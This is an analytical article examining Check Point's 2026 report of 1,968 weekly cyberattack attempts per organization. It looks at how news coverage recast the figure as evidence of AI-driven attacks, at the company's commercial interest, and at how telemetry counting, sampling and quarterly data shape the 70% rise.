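# Check Point's figure of 1,968 weekly cyberattacks per organization, and whether AI explains it

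## What Check Point reported

Check Point Software Technologies is a cybersecurity company that sells firewalls (which filter traffic between an organization's network and the internet) and protection for email, cloud services and office devices. It says it protects more than 100,000 organizations. On 28 January 2026 it published its *Cyber Security Report 2026*, the 14th in a yearly series, and announced that organizations had each faced an average of 1,968 cyberattacks a week in 2025. Trade sites and news outlets from Argentina to South Korea repeated the figure, and many presented it as a measure of artificial intelligence's effect on crime.

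In its press release, Check Point (2026) called the figure a 70% increase since 2023, "as attackers increasingly leverage automation and AI" to move faster, work at a larger scale and strike several parts of a company's systems at once. The release doesn't give the change from 2024, but in a blog post Check Point reported an 18% rise in one year and referred to 1,968 "attack attempts" a week. "Attempts" is the more accurate word because the count includes attacks that Check Point's products blocked.

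In the press release, the word "as" can mean "while", in which case the sentence reports two things that happened over the same years, or "because", in which case it gives the cause of the increase. The phrase also lists automation before AI. Automation here means software that carries out the steps of an attack without a person at each step, and criminals had such software long before the current AI tools existed. The release does not divide the 1,968 into attacks made with AI and attacks made without it.

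Lotem Finkelstein, Check Point's vice president of research, leaned toward AI as an explanation, saying that "AI is changing the mechanics of cyber attacks, not just their volume." This wording presupposes that AI affects the volume of attacks. Finkelstein was more cautious about methods, describing attackers moving from manual work to higher levels of automation, with "early signs" of autonomous techniques, in which an AI system chooses and carries out most of the steps.

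Check Point Research, the company's research arm, compiles the report. Much of the data is telemetry, the records that security products send back to their maker about events such as a blocked file or a suspicious connection. These records reveal a good deal about Check Point's customers but little about other organizations. Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026) also draws on studies of software flaws and investigations of particular attackers, and in their summary the researchers describe AI as a "force multiplier" that speeds up familiar techniques. In Check Point Research's *2025* (2026), a behind-the-scenes account of the year, they write that much of what they uncover never reaches the public and is used to improve the company's protections.

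### The other findings

Several of the report's other headline findings concern ransomware or social engineering. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The term now also covers attacks in which a gang steals data without locking it and threatens to publish it on a leak site, a web page where the gang names its victims. Many gangs use a rental model called ransomware as a service, in which one group supplies the software and outside "affiliates" carry out the attacks for a share of the money. Qilin, the most active such group of 2025, let its affiliates keep 80 to 85% of the proceeds, according to Check Point's *Security Report Iberia 2026* (2026), the edition for Spain and Portugal. Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up access, money or information, for example by phoning a company's help desk, posing as an employee and asking for a new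 password.

Check Point's main findings beyond the weekly average were these:

- Attackers use AI at more stages of their work, including scouting targets, deceiving people and deciding what to do next during an operation.
- The number of extorted ransomware victims rose 53% in a year and the number of new ransomware-as-a-service groups rose 50%, while the trade broke up into smaller, specialized gangs.
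- Use of ClickFix, a deception in which a fake error or verification page persuades people to run harmful instructions on their own computers, grew by 500%.
- Impersonation by phone developed into more organized attempts to break into companies.
- Attackers increasingly relay their traffic through routers, remote-access equipment and other connected devices that nobody monitors, so that it blends in with legitimate traffic.
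- Over three months, 89% of organizations encountered risky prompts (requests typed into AI tools), and Check Point classed about one prompt in 41 as high-risk, meaning likely to expose sensitive data.
- Lakera, an AI-security firm that Check Point had bought, found security weaknesses in 40% of 10,000 MCP servers, which are programs that give an AI system access to outside tools or data.
- Governments and their allies increasingly timed cyber operations to fit armed conflicts, as when Iranian operators watched the area around Israel's Weizmann Institute through hacked security cameras before and during a missile strike.

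The findings about prompts and MCP servers concern the AI that companies themselves use, not attackers' use of AI. Check Point nevertheless put the prompt figures, which are about office workers, in its press release under the heading "AI-Driven Attacks Become More Autonomous", where a hurried reader will take them as evidence about attackers.

Some figures differ between Check Point's publications. The blog post reports a 48% rise in extorted victims, while the press release reports 53%. The blog post also differs from the press release in putting the share of organizations with risky prompts at 90% and the share of high-risk prompts at one in 48. The Iberian edition matches the press release on all three figures and gives the number of ransomware victims behind the 53%, which is more than 7,960 whose data appeared on leak sites. The email figures differ much more. The blog post says 46%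 of all emails with attachments were malicious, while the Iberian edition says about one in 68, or 1.5%, so the two figures cannot describe the same thing. The weekly average of 1,968 and its two growth rates are the same wherever Check Point gives them, so these discrepancies don't affect the headline number, but they are a reason to check which document a quoted percentage comes from.

### How the claim changed in retelling

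Coverage began on the day of the release. In South Africa, the headline of Tredger (2026), *Global cyber attacks at all-time high as AI spreads*, kept Check Point's ambiguous "as". In the British edition of the trade site SecurityBrief, the headline of Lagonsin (2026), *AI drives 70% surge in weekly cyber attacks in 2025*, presented a two-year rise as a one-year rise, when the increase in 2025 alone was 18%. It also turned a stated association into a cause. Check Point did use the same verb in the release, writing that AI "is driving" one of the fastest shifts the security industry has seen, but it was describing a change in security rather than the number of attacks. The article under the headline is accurate. Lagonsin dated the 70% rise from 2023 and wrote that Check Point "links" it to automation and AI.

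A day later the same site ran a second article, Lagonsin (2026), *AI-fuelled cyber attacks surge 70%, Check Point warns*. This headline gives no period for the increase. Check Point had counted all attacks, but "AI-fuelled cyber attacks" sounds like a count of the attacks that used AI, which the release does not contain. On 4 February the site's Asian edition did the same with Williams (2026), *AI-driven cyber attacks surge in Check Point 2026 report*. This is probably the easiest of the alterations to miss, because every number in the story can be right while the headline describes a different quantity.

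National releases and local coverage continued through February and into March, and people writing in other languages interpreted "as" differently. When Check Point announced the report in South Korea on 3 March, ZDNet Korea gave the rise since 2023 and said it had happened "because" attackers were using automation and AI. In Taiwan, 網管人's *Check Point Software 2026 網路安全報告* put a full stop after the 70% and began the next sentence with "in addition", which removed the causal link. A Bulgarian report, Евроком's *Всяка организация е обект на близо 2000 кибератаки седмично* (2026), had already gone further than the original by attributing the increase "mainly" to wider use of automation and AI.

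News coverage changed other details too. In Poland, XYZ's *Duży wzrost ataków na firmy. AI staje się sojusznikiem cyberprzestępców* cited unnamed experts for the fairly restrained claim that AI was one of the causes, but reported Finkelstein's "early signs" of autonomous techniques as the first autonomous attacks. Sitios Argentina's *Alertan sobre récord de ataques globales* misreported the risky prompts as warnings, saying that 89% of organizations had received notices of AI-related risks.

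India's numbers fit the global story only loosely. Organizations there averaged 3,195 attacks a week, well above the world figure, but that average had grown only 2% since 2024. NCN Online's *Check Point Software's 2026 Cyber Security Report Finds India Sees 3,195 Weekly* put the increase in its headline. DQ Channels also reported the 2% increase, but its article opens with a "sharp rise in AI-driven cyber attacks" across global and Indian networks and adds that Check Point's report "attributes" the worldwide growth to automation and AI.

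### Check Point's interest in the message

Check Point sells protection against cyberattacks, so it gains when customers believe that attacks are multiplying and that older defenses no longer suffice. The advice in its press release closely matches what it sells. Check Point recommends a "prevention-first approach", and a few paragraphs later describes its own approach to security in the same words. It also recommends that organizations unify their view of office, cloud and other systems, and its Infinity Platform unifies the management of such systems, according to the company description at the end of the release.

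The introduction to the Iberian edition is more direct. In it, Mario García, who runs Check Point's business in Spain and Portugal, presents the purchases of Lakera, Cyata, Cyclops and Rotate as additions to what the company can offer customers who are adopting AI. The report's warning about MCP servers is based on a finding by Lakera, which sells products to address that risk.

Check Point openly uses its *Cyber Security Report 2026* for marketing. The web page for the report and its webinars has a button for booking a product demonstration, and the opening briefing pairs Finkelstein with the company's chief marketing officer, Brett Theiss. The researchers call the report their flagship research publication, but Check Point describes it in marketing language, as a "flagship annual asset", on a download page that displays customers' logos.

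The message also reached readers through paid channels. On 7 April 2026, the Reuters website carried Check Point's *AI is reshaping cybercrime and businesses are struggling to keep pace* (2026), with Check Point Software named as the author. The article cites a 23% rise in attacks on British organizations, describes many organizations as moving toward "prevention-first" systems, and ends by inviting readers to download the report. A notice at the bottom states that the piece is advertiser content created and paid for by The Business Reporter, and that neither Reuters News nor Reuters Plus, the agency's brand marketing studio, was involved. MSSP Alert's *Check Point Cyber Security Report 2026* offers the trade site's readers the report itself and lists Check Point as the sponsor.

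In October 2026 the Ukrainian technology site Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Check Point* (2026) that the average for September had reached 2,803 attacks a week, 48% more than a year before. The site lists Check Point among its "special partners".

In August the Chinese information-security journal Cismag summarized the report and added a short comment, which the portal Sina (新浪网) republished as *情报洞察｜《2026年网络安全报告》* (2026). The commentator accepted that AI was making attacks more cunning, but said that a report from a security company can hardly avoid the suspicion of promoting products. The commentator also doubted that defenders would adopt AI as fast as Check Point urged, since many lack the data and the staff.

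That suspicion is fair, but it does not make the count wrong. Only a company with products in many networks can collect telemetry on this scale, and Check Point uses the same research to protect its paying customers. Its commercial interest more likely influenced how it presented the number. It led with the 70% increase over two years and left the 18% figure to a blog post, and it put AI in the title of a release whose main figure covers attacks of every kind. Check Point also published a caveat that does not help its sales pitch. The Iberian edition concedes that AI's part in an attack is rarely visible, although the press release ties a record number of attacks to AI.

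## What is counted as an attack, and who is in the average

Check Point calculates the 1,968 figure by collecting its customers' telemetry in one database, counting the attempted attacks, and dividing the total by the number of organizations and the number of weeks. An attempt counts whether or not it could have succeeded. At that rate, the average organization faced about 102,000 attempts in 2025. Nearly all of them must have failed, since no organization could survive that many successful attacks in a year.

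### From a detection to an average

Much of the recording happens at the gateway, a device or program through which a customer's internet traffic passes. If an employee clicks a link to a web page that Check Point has classified as malicious, the gateway blocks the page and logs the event. If the customer shares such information, the gateway also sends Check Point an event number, the web address and the external internet addresses involved. Check Point tells administrators that it obscures the source address and stores the data in aggregated form.

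Other products keep similar records for email, cloud services, phones, and endpoints such as laptops and office computers. Maya Horowitz, then Check Point's vice president of research, listed all of these as sources of telemetry in *The State of Cyber Security 2025* (2025), the edition before the one with the 1,968 figure. She put the company's reach at more than 170 countries. An organization that buys every product gives Check Point more places to detect an attack than one that has only a gateway, and it will tend to have a higher count for that reason alone.

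The records go to ThreatCloud AI, the database in which Check Point collects and analyzes its customers' telemetry. When it published the average for 2023, Check Point named ThreatCloud AI as the source and wrote that it draws on 150,000 connected networks, millions of endpoints, the company's own researchers and dozens of external feeds. Such feeds usually supply indicators of compromise, clues such as a web address or a file's fingerprint that point to a known attack. These indicators help products recognize attacks, but Check Point does not say whether they add to the number of attacks it reports. The "AI" in the database's name refers to Check Point's detection tools, not to attackers' use of AI.

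ThreatCloud AI also sends information back to the products. In Check Point's example, one customer's protection blocks a previously unknown malicious link in the United States, and less than two seconds later another customer's protection can block the same link in Australia. The number of detections thus depends on what Check Point can recognize as well as on what attackers send. Check Point's page about the database advertises that its newer technology blocks four times as many new phishing attacks as older tools that match known signatures, and five times as many attacks that misuse the domain name system, the internet's address book. If those claims are right, two customers could receive identical traffic and have very different counts only because one of them had the newer technology.

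The average also depends on what Check Point counts as one organization. According to its *ThreatCloud AI Privacy Data Sheet* (2024), the data may include a customer identifier and a device identifier, so the company can assign many devices to one customer. Check Point does not explain in its announcements whether it counts a corporation with ten subsidiaries as one organization or eleven, or how it counts a service provider that protects dozens of small firms.

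This choice could change the average substantially. Check Point says it protects more than 100,000 organizations, but it counts 150,000 connected networks. If 100,000 organizations averaged 1,968 attacks a week, the total would be about 197 million, and dividing that by 150,000 networks would give 1,312. Check Point also doesn't say in its announcements whether the average includes customers with no detections in a given week. Excluding them would raise it.

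### How repeated attempts can change the count

The press release and blog post about the 1,968 figure do not define what counts as one attack, and neither does the passage on weekly attacks in the 2025 edition. Check Point Research refers readers to the full 2026 report for its methodology. Check Point's public product manuals show how its products log detections, which narrows the possibilities but does not establish how the researchers count attacks.

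How repeated attempts are counted is the least clear. An infected computer that tries to contact the same criminal server once a minute for ten hours makes 600 attempts. According to Check Point's *Configuring Advanced Threat Prevention Settings*, a manual for an older version of the software, a gateway by default merges such activity into one log entry per ten-hour session, though customers can change the session length. The entry also records the number of repeats, so the same infection can appear as one attack or as 600, depending on whether the researchers count entries or attempts.

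Gateways also send statistics files to Check Point's cloud, according to the company's manual *Monitoring Threat Prevention*, which covers later versions. Check Point could therefore count from data other than the log entries an administrator sees.

The merging rule also differs between protections. In *IPS vs. Anti-virus/Anti-bot Log Suppression*, a thread on Check Point's user forum, Timothy_Hall pointed out that one support article gave an interval of two minutes for the intrusion prevention system, which searches traffic for known attack patterns, while another gave ten hours. He suggested that most protections now use ten hours, some basic traffic checks still use two minutes, and 39 core protections log every repeat. A forum administrator replied that this sounded correct. Under those rules, an attempt repeated every minute for ten hours would leave one log entry with the ten-hour interval,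 about 300 with the two-minute interval, and 600 if the protection logs every repeat.

Other makers of security equipment face the same problem. Juniper's *IDP Event Logging* describes a detection system that also combines identical events into single log entries, and customers can configure how it does so. The page covers the logs on a customer's device and does not define an industry-wide attack count. It does show why two companies that watched the same traffic could honestly report different totals. Another vendor's figure is therefore not comparable with Check Point's unless both companies explain how they treat repeats.

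Some entries may be false alarms. In the older manual, Check Point warns that catching elusive attacks requires broad protections, which may react to unusual system behavior or a customer's home-built software but "not an actual attack". On its ThreatCloud AI page, the company promises "near zero false positives". Both statements can be true if most customers switch the broad protections off, and the manual advises customers to consider using only protections with a high confidence level. A cautious customer that leaves everything on will have more alarms and probably a higher attack count.

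Gateway settings can also lower the count. Administrators can let a gateway skip intrusion prevention under heavy load, and if the inspection software fails, the gateway lets all traffic through by default. An attack that arrives at those times can reach its target undetected. Check Point recommends skipping intrusion prevention under load only while a customer is setting the system up, so these settings probably affect the average less than the treatment of repeats does.

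### Attack, incident and breach

A count of attempts is different from a count of incidents or breaches. An incident is an event that harmed or endangered an organization's systems or data and required a response. A breach is an incident in which an intruder got access to data or systems. News stories often use the three words interchangeably, but one event can add a lot to one count and nothing to another.

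Suppose a criminal sends a phishing message, an email that imitates a trusted sender, to 300 employees of one company. The email filter checks each copy and may log 300 detections, about 15% of the average organization's weekly total. A researcher who groups messages into campaigns would count one attack, and if the filter stops every copy, there is no incident.

Suppose one copy gets through and an employee types a password into a fake login page, then notices the mistake. The security staff have to reset the password and check the account, so the company has had an incident. If the criminal uses the password first and reads the employee's mail, the company has also had a breach. Counted by message, the number of attacks is then 299, one fewer than the 300 counted if every copy had been blocked.

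A scan can inflate the count even more. Scanning means sending short requests to many internet addresses to learn which ones answer and what software they run. A program that probes 500 addresses at a university might produce 500 detections, one or none, depending on which protections are active and how they merge repeats. Software can finish such a scan in minutes, and 500 detections would equal about a quarter of an average week's attacks. A scan usually requires no action, so it is usually neither an incident nor a breach.

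It is unclear whether Check Point includes scans in the weekly average. In the 2025 edition, it noted beside a chart of malware types that the numbers "exclude general scans and only deal with direct attacks". The weekly average in the same chapter has no such note. It may still exclude scans, but Check Point evidently has data that includes them and sometimes filters them out.

An intruder who logs in with a stolen password can look like an employee working from home. If no security product raises an alarm, the breach adds nothing to Check Point's count. The security staff treat it as an incident only once they discover it, perhaps months later.

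Check Point's *Cyber Security Report, 2024* (2024) describes a breach at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. In October 2023 an intruder used stolen credentials to enter Okta's customer-support system, and the breach affected everyone who used that system. Check Point wrote that ransomware attacks in 2025 rarely depended on new software flaws and instead relied on existing access. An attacker who already has access needs fewer of the noisy attempts that security products detect well.

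Check Point's researchers distinguish "attack attempts" from "incidents" in places. In the edition covering 2023, they wrote that the average educational institution was hit with more than 2,000 "attack attempts" a week, and used "incidents" for cases the company's response team handled. Nearly half of those incidents involved ransomware.

The same edition shows that a sector with fewer attempted attacks can have more ransomware victims. Manufacturers faced an average of 919 attempts a week in 2023, which ranked tenth out of 16 sectors and was less than half the number at schools and universities. Yet they made up 22% of the victims that ransomware groups named on leak sites, the largest share of any sector. Because there are many manufacturers, that share does not measure the risk to any one of them.

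### Whose attacks are in the data

The data comes from Check Point's customers, so it excludes organizations that buy only from its competitors or have no security products of this kind. The customers include small firms and large enterprises, but the announcements do not give the proportions. A large company has more employees who can receive a malicious email and more machines that a scan can reach. If Check Point's customers are larger than the average organization, as seems likely for a company that sells business firewalls, 1,968 is too high for a typical small business.

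Customers can also opt out of sharing data. An administrator can clear a box marked "Share anonymous attack information" in the settings for two of the gateway's protections, and Check Point's software for laptops and other endpoints has a similar setting for anonymized telemetry. The company does not say how many customers opt out. Those with the strictest secrecy rules, such as defense contractors, have a reason to, and their absence could raise or lower the average.

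Sharing rules may also make some kinds of attack more visible to Check Point than others. If a customer shared data from its gateway but not from its laptops, Check Point would see a blocked web page but miss a malicious file on a USB stick. The average may therefore not count every attack, even at the organizations in the sample.

### Countries and sectors in 2025

The world average covers countries whose own averages differ widely. The figures in the table come from the German coverage of Check Point's 2026 report, except for India's average, which NCN Online reported, and Singapore's, which is from the article by Williams.

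| Country | Weekly attacks per organization, 2025 | Compared with the world average of 1,968 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switzerland | 1,138 | 42% lower |
| Germany | 1,223 | 38% lower |
| United Kingdom | 1,279 | 35% lower |
| United States | 1,434 | 27% lower |
| Austria | 1,665 | 15% lower |
| Singapore | 2,272 | 15% higher |
| India | 3,195 | 62% higher |

The global figure of "nearly 2,000" attacks a week per organization is about 60% higher than Germany's average. The German article also called Germany the eleventh most attacked country in the world, but that ranking probably covers only a selection of countries, because whole regions had averages far above Germany's. In the first quarter of 2025, African organizations averaged 3,286 attacks a week, compared with 1,925 worldwide, according to BusinessGhana's *Q1 2025 Global Cyber Attack Report from Check Point Software*. By October, Latin America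 had overtaken Africa, according to BusinessGhana's *Check Point Research Reports Global Cyber Attacks Average 1 938 Weekly* (2025).

The United States average is more than a quarter below the world's, yet Check Point found that more than half of the known ransomware victims of 2025 were based there. Both can be true because the weekly average is a rate per organization, while the ransomware figure is a share of all victims, and the United States has a great many companies that are attractive targets for extortion. A low rate of attempts therefore should not give an American company much reassurance.

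Education has a high average in every set of figures. In the second quarter of 2025, educational institutions averaged 4,388 attacks a week against 1,984 for all organizations, Cybersecurity Asia reported. In Germany, education averaged 2,885 over the whole year, followed by energy and utilities at 2,011 and telecommunications at 1,932. (The German education figure is about 236% of the national average, or 136% more than it, though the German article said 235% more.) Indian educational institutions averaged 7,684, ahead of government at 4,912 and business services at 3,747.

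In all three cases, education's average was 2.2 to 2.4 times the overall average. The pattern continued into 2026. The European research network organization GÉANT's notice *Back-to-School Cyber Risks Surge as Education Remains the World’s Most Attacked Sector* gives Check Point's averages for January to July as 4,696 in education and 2,150 across 23 industries. Government ranked second, far behind education.

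Check Point attributes the high numbers for schools and universities to the large amounts of personal information they store and to their investment in security, which the edition covering 2023 describes as low. Both explanations are plausible, but size could account for part of the gap. A university counts as one organization even if 20,000 people use its network, often on their own laptops. At 4,388 attempts a week, that would be about one attempt for every five people. A firm with 50 employees and 400 attempts a week would have eight per person, although its total is less than a tenth of the university's. Check Point's announcements contain no figures per employee or per device.

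Sector figures also depend on how Check Point sorts its customers. The edition covering 2023 had 16 sectors, and the next had 23. For 2024, Check Point reported 845 attacks a week for information technology, a fall of 34%. A drop from 1,286 to 845 would be 34%, and 1,286 was the figure reported a year earlier for internet and managed service providers, which sounds like a narrower group. If Check Point did compare those two groups, some of the fall could come from counting different companies.

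### Two averages for India

Check Point has published two averages for India in 2025 that don't match. The one in the table, from its global report, is 3,195 attacks a week per organization. Its report on cybersecurity in India puts the average across all industries at 2,011, according to Electronics Media's *India Faces Over 2,000 Cyberattacks Weekly per Organization in 2025*. The global report's figure is 59% higher.

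Different dates might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The India report includes fraud losses up to February 2025 and malware infections from March to May, so its average may cover only the early part of the year. *Alarming 44 per cent increase in cyber attacks*, an Indian article on the 2025 edition of Check Point's global report, gave 3,291 attacks a week over the previous six months. For dates alone to explain the gap, the average would have had to fall by almost 40% soon afterwards and then recover strongly. If it was 2,011 for the first half of 2025, for example, it would have had to average about 4,380 in the second half to produce 3,195 for the year.

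The two reports do agree about education. The India report gives a range of 4,248 to 9,817 attacks a week, and the global report's 7,684 falls inside it. This suggests that the difference lies in the other sectors or in how the researchers combined them. They might have used a different group of customers, excluded some kinds of detection or averaged the sectors differently. Check Point has not explained the discrepancy in either announcement.

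The article about the lower figure for India, 2,011, calls it "significantly higher than global averages", but it is 2% higher than the global figure of 1,968. That description fits 3,195 much better, so 2,011 may be the outlier. The 3,195 figure is better supported for India because it is also close to the earlier six-month average, though the same company has published both figures.

### How a few organizations can raise the mean

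The 1,968 is a mean, the total number of attacks divided by the number of organizations, so it may be far from what a typical organization experiences. If 95 out of 100 organizations each saw 500 attacks a week and the other five each saw 30,000, the total would be 197,500 and the mean 1,975. That is almost exactly Check Point's figure, but none of the 100 organizations would have seen close to that many attacks. The median, the middle value when the organizations are ranked by number of attacks, would be 500.

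The five heavily attacked organizations account for 76% of all attacks in this example. If one of them stops being a customer, the mean for the remaining 99 falls 14% to 1,692. If all five stay and receive 20% more attacks, the mean rises 15% to 2,275. In both cases, the other organizations receive as many attacks as before, and the median is still 500.

Check Point's real data is probably less extreme, but its sector figures show a similar pattern. In 2024, only four of the 23 sectors in the 2025 edition were above the overall average of 1,673: education, government, healthcare and telecommunications. India's figures for 2025 are similar, with five sectors above the national average of 3,195 and the sixth, energy and utilities, below it at 3,116. These are averages of whole sectors, so they don't show how attacks are spread among individual organizations, where the differences may be much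 larger.

A median would show how many attempts an ordinary organization can expect, which many readers want to know. Neither the press release nor the blog post gives a median or the number of organizations in the average. Check Point could easily publish both, since it can already calculate the mean.

For some threats, Check Point also reports the share of organizations that faced at least one attempt. It reported that 10% of organizations faced an attempted ransomware attack in 2023, and that 19% faced an attempt in 2024 to install an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and other data. A few busy networks cannot distort this measure, because an organization with one detection counts as much as one with 10,000. However, the share does not rise when attacks increase only at organizations that were already targets.

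### How a changing sample can raise the mean

Even if Check Point counted every attempt perfectly, the average could rise because the organizations in the sample changed. Suppose that organizations in one region always see 1,200 attacks a week and those in another always see 3,000. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the averages for Germany and India, respectively. If 80% of the sample is in the quieter region, the overall average is 0.8 × 1,200 + 0.2 × 3,000 = 1,560. If Check Point then wins customers in the busier region until the split is 60 to 40, the average becomes 0.6 × 1,200 + 0.4 × 3,000 = 1,920.

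That is a rise of 23%, although no organization in either region faces more attacks. If the quieter region instead grew to 90% of the sample, the average would fall to 1,380. The mix of sectors and company sizes affects the average in the same way, so signing up many universities would raise it and signing up many small shops would probably lower it.

A shift in Check Point's customer base between countries cannot fully explain the rise in its average, because the averages within countries also rose in 2025, by 23% in both the United States and the United Kingdom and by 14% in Germany. A shift toward larger customers or more heavily attacked sectors within each country could still have contributed. Check Point's researchers could rule this out by following a fixed group of customers that use the same products in both years. The customer identifiers in ThreatCloud AI should make this possible,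 but Check Point does not mention such a comparison in its press release or blog post.

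## What "record" and "up 70% since 2023" mean

The 70% increase is from an average of 1,158 weekly attacks per organization in 2023 to 1,968 in 2025. Check Point's earlier publications show that the average dipped in the second half of 2023, rose sharply between January and September 2024, and then rose slowly until the end of 2025. Check Point's press release (2026) doesn't mention 2024, so a reader could easily assume the rise was steady.

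### The arithmetic of the 70%

Dividing 1,968 by 1,158 gives 1.70, an increase of 70%. The yearly increases give the same result. A post about schools, Check Point's *The 8 Things You Should Know About Cyber Attacks*, puts the 2024 average at 1,673, up 44% from 2023. Check Point's *The Trends Defining Cyber Security in 2026* reports the 18% increase for 2025. Growth in successive years multiplies, so the two increases combine to 1.44 × 1.18 = 1.70.

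| Year | Weekly attacks per organization | Change on the year before, as announced |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 1,168 | +38% |
| 2023 | 1,158 | +1% |
| 2024 | 1,673 | +44% |
| 2025 | 1,968 | +18% |

The first two rows are inconsistent, since 1,158 is less than 1,168. One number is probably mislabeled, as explained below. The rest of the table is consistent. The average rose by 810 attacks a week between 2023 and 2025, and 515 of that increase, or 64%, had occurred by 2024.

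Growth of 30% a year would also produce a 70% increase over two years. A company that based its security budget on that rate would be relying on growth that Check Point did not record in either year.

### The jump in 2024

Quarterly figures show when the increase happened. Check Point Research's *Shifting Attack Landscapes and Sectors in Q1 2024* (2024) reported an average of 1,308 weekly attacks per organization for January to March, 28% more than in the previous quarter. Check Point Research (2024) then reported 1,636 for April to June, up another 25%, and Check Point's *A Closer Look at Q3 2024* reported 1,876 for July to September, up another 15%.

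In the table below, "about" marks a number calculated from Check Point's other figures. For example, the 1,876 was 75% higher than the average for the same quarter of 2023, so the 2023 average must have been about 1,072.

| Quarter | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January to March | – | about 1,246 | 1,308 | 1,925 |
| April to June | about 1,165 | 1,258 | 1,636 | 1,984 |
| July to September | over 1,130 | about 1,072 | 1,876 | about 1,968 |
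| October to December | 1,168 | about 1,022 | about 1,872 | about 1,989 |

Two separate calculations give nearly the same weekly average for the last quarter of 2024. If the whole year averaged 1,673 attacks per organization and the first three quarters are as published, the fourth averaged 1,872. The second calculation uses the monthly reports for 2025, which give each month's change from a year earlier. The averages were 1,938 for October, up 5% (Check Point Research, 2025); 2,003 for November, up 4% (Check Point Research, 2025); and 2,027 for December, up 9% (Check Point Research). Those changes imply averages of about 1,846, 1,926 and 1,860 for the same months of 2024, or 1,877 for the quarter. *Alarming 44 per cent increase in cyber attacks*, the Indian article on the 2025 edition, gives a slightly lower world average of 1,847 for roughly the second half of 2024.

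The average therefore rose by about 84% in the nine months between the last quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then by about 6% over the next five quarters. By October 2024 it was about 1,846, which is 688 above the yearly average for 2023. The yearly average for 2025 is 810 above it, so about 85% of the increase had already happened. Rounding in the published 5% could change that share by only about one percentage point either way. A jump within a few months also fits poorly with any explanation in which AI tools spread gradually.

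Some of the jump was a recovery. The average was 1,258 in the second quarter of 2023 and fell by almost a fifth by the end of the year. The rise to 1,876 was 49% when measured from that earlier peak. The weak second half of 2023 also lowered the yearly average used to calculate the 70%. If the average had stayed at 1,258 for all of 2023, the increase to 2025 would have been 56%.

### Why 2025 still showed an 18% rise

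About two-thirds of the 18% rise in 2025 comes from growth that had already happened during 2024. If every quarter of 2025 had merely matched the 1,872 attempts of the last quarter of 2024, the yearly average would still have risen 12%, because the 2024 average included a low first quarter.

The announced year-on-year growth rates fell through 2025 as the earlier periods used for comparison began to include the jump. For the first quarter, Check Point reported a 47% rise to 1,925. Check Point Research's *Global Cyber Attacks Surge 21% in Q2 2025* gave a higher average, 1,984, but a smaller increase of 21%. The increase was 10% in August, according to Check Point Research's *Check Point releases its Global Threat Intelligence Report for August 2025* (2025), and 5% in October and 4% in November. A journalist who covered only the April announcement would have reported that attacks were up by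 nearly half, although the average that spring was 3% higher than it had been the previous autumn.

Latin America is an extreme case of the same effect. Organizations there averaged 1,267 attacks a week in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,667 in the second. Check Point later reported that the region's average for the first quarter of 2025 was 108% higher than a year earlier, the largest increase of any region. That works out to about 2,635 attacks a week, slightly fewer than in the second quarter of 2024, so the increase had already happened nearly a year before.

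The growth rate depends heavily on which dates are compared. The last quarter of 2025 was 6% above the last quarter of 2024 and 95% above the last quarter of 2023. Check Point's 70% is a fair comparison of full years, but it is a poor measure of how fast attempts were increasing when Check Point published it.

### Whether Check Point changed how it counts

A jump this large could come from a change in Check Point's method or its group of customers in 2024. The company announced no such change in its third-quarter post or in the release that introduced the 44% (Check Point, 2025). The source note in the third-quarter post lists 150,000 connected networks, as does the note to the 2023 figures. In mid-2025 the number was "more than 150,000". A round number that stays the same for a year and a half probably isn't a current count of customers, so we can't use it to tell whether the sample grew.

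For the second quarter of 2024, Check Point reported an increase of 30% over the year before. Dividing that quarter's average of 1,636 by 1.30 gives 1,258, the same average Check Point had published for the second quarter of 2023, so it had not recalculated its older data when the new figures rose sharply. If it did introduce a new way of counting in spring 2024, it applied the method only to new data, and both the 44% and the 70% would compare two different kinds of count. The published figures are also consistent with no change in method, in which case both percentages compare counts made the same way.

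The regional averages rule out one explanation. All five regions rose between the first and third quarters of 2024:

| Region | January to March 2024 | July to September 2024 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Africa | 2,372 | 3,370 | 42% |
| Asia-Pacific | 2,133 | 2,863 | 34% |
| Latin America | 1,267 | 2,844 | 124% |
| Europe | 1,030 | 1,557 | 51% |
| North America | 972 | 1,298 | 34% |

The average rose in every region, so a shift of customers between regions cannot explain the jump. The jump could still come from a change in which customers were sampled within each region, a new detection engine or logging rule that reached customers worldwide at about the same time, or a worldwide increase in attacks.

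Latin America's swing is hard to explain by attackers' behavior alone. Its average fell from 1,663 over the first three quarters of 2023 to 1,267 at the start of 2024, then more than doubled in a single quarter. When the average was low, Check Point suggested that defenses had improved or that criminals had temporarily moved elsewhere. Better defenses would not disappear in three months. Criminals might well have returned, but the data might also have regained a few very heavily attacked customers who had been missing from it. The year-on-year increase for hardware makers jumped in a similar way, from 37% in the first quarter to 183% in the second. That looks more like the effect of one or two new targets in a small group of companies than a change across the industry.

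Check Point attributed the second-quarter rise to the spread of digital technology, criminals' use of AI and machine learning, the profits from ransomware and phishing, geopolitical tension and weaknesses in supply chains. All of these had been developing for years, so none explains why the average rose by about 25% from the previous quarter. Check Point did not say which had changed.

The jump probably reflects some real increase, because the average has never returned to its 2023 level. Within a few months, an isolated campaign would have faded and a logging error would have been corrected. Only Check Point could establish how much of the jump was real, by recounting the 2023 and 2024 data under one set of rules.

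### Figures that changed after publication

The mismatch between 2022 and 2023 comes from two announcements made a month apart. On 5 January 2023, Check Point Research (2023) gave 1,168 as the average for the fourth quarter of 2022 and called it an all-time high. In February, Check Point Research's *2023 Security Report* (2023) gave the same number as the average for all of 2022. The two statements can't both be right, because a year's average must be lower than its highest quarter when the other quarters are lower, and *Third quarter of 2022 reveals increase in cyberattacks* (Check Point Research, 2022) put the third quarter at just over 1,130. The February announcement most likely mislabeled the quarterly figure as the yearly one.

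When Check Point later described the 1,158 of 2023 as a 1% increase, it must have been using a 2022 average of about 1,147. That resolves most, but not all, of the mismatch. *A Continuing Cyber-Storm with Increasing Ransomware Threats* (Check Point Research, 2023) gives an average of 1,200 for the first three quarters of 2023, up 3%, which implies about 1,165 for the same months of 2022. For all of 2022 to average 1,147, the fourth quarter would have had to average about 1,093. Rounding could raise that to perhaps 1,145, still below the "all-time high" of 1,168. Check Point seems to have lowered that figure afterward or averaged the year differently.

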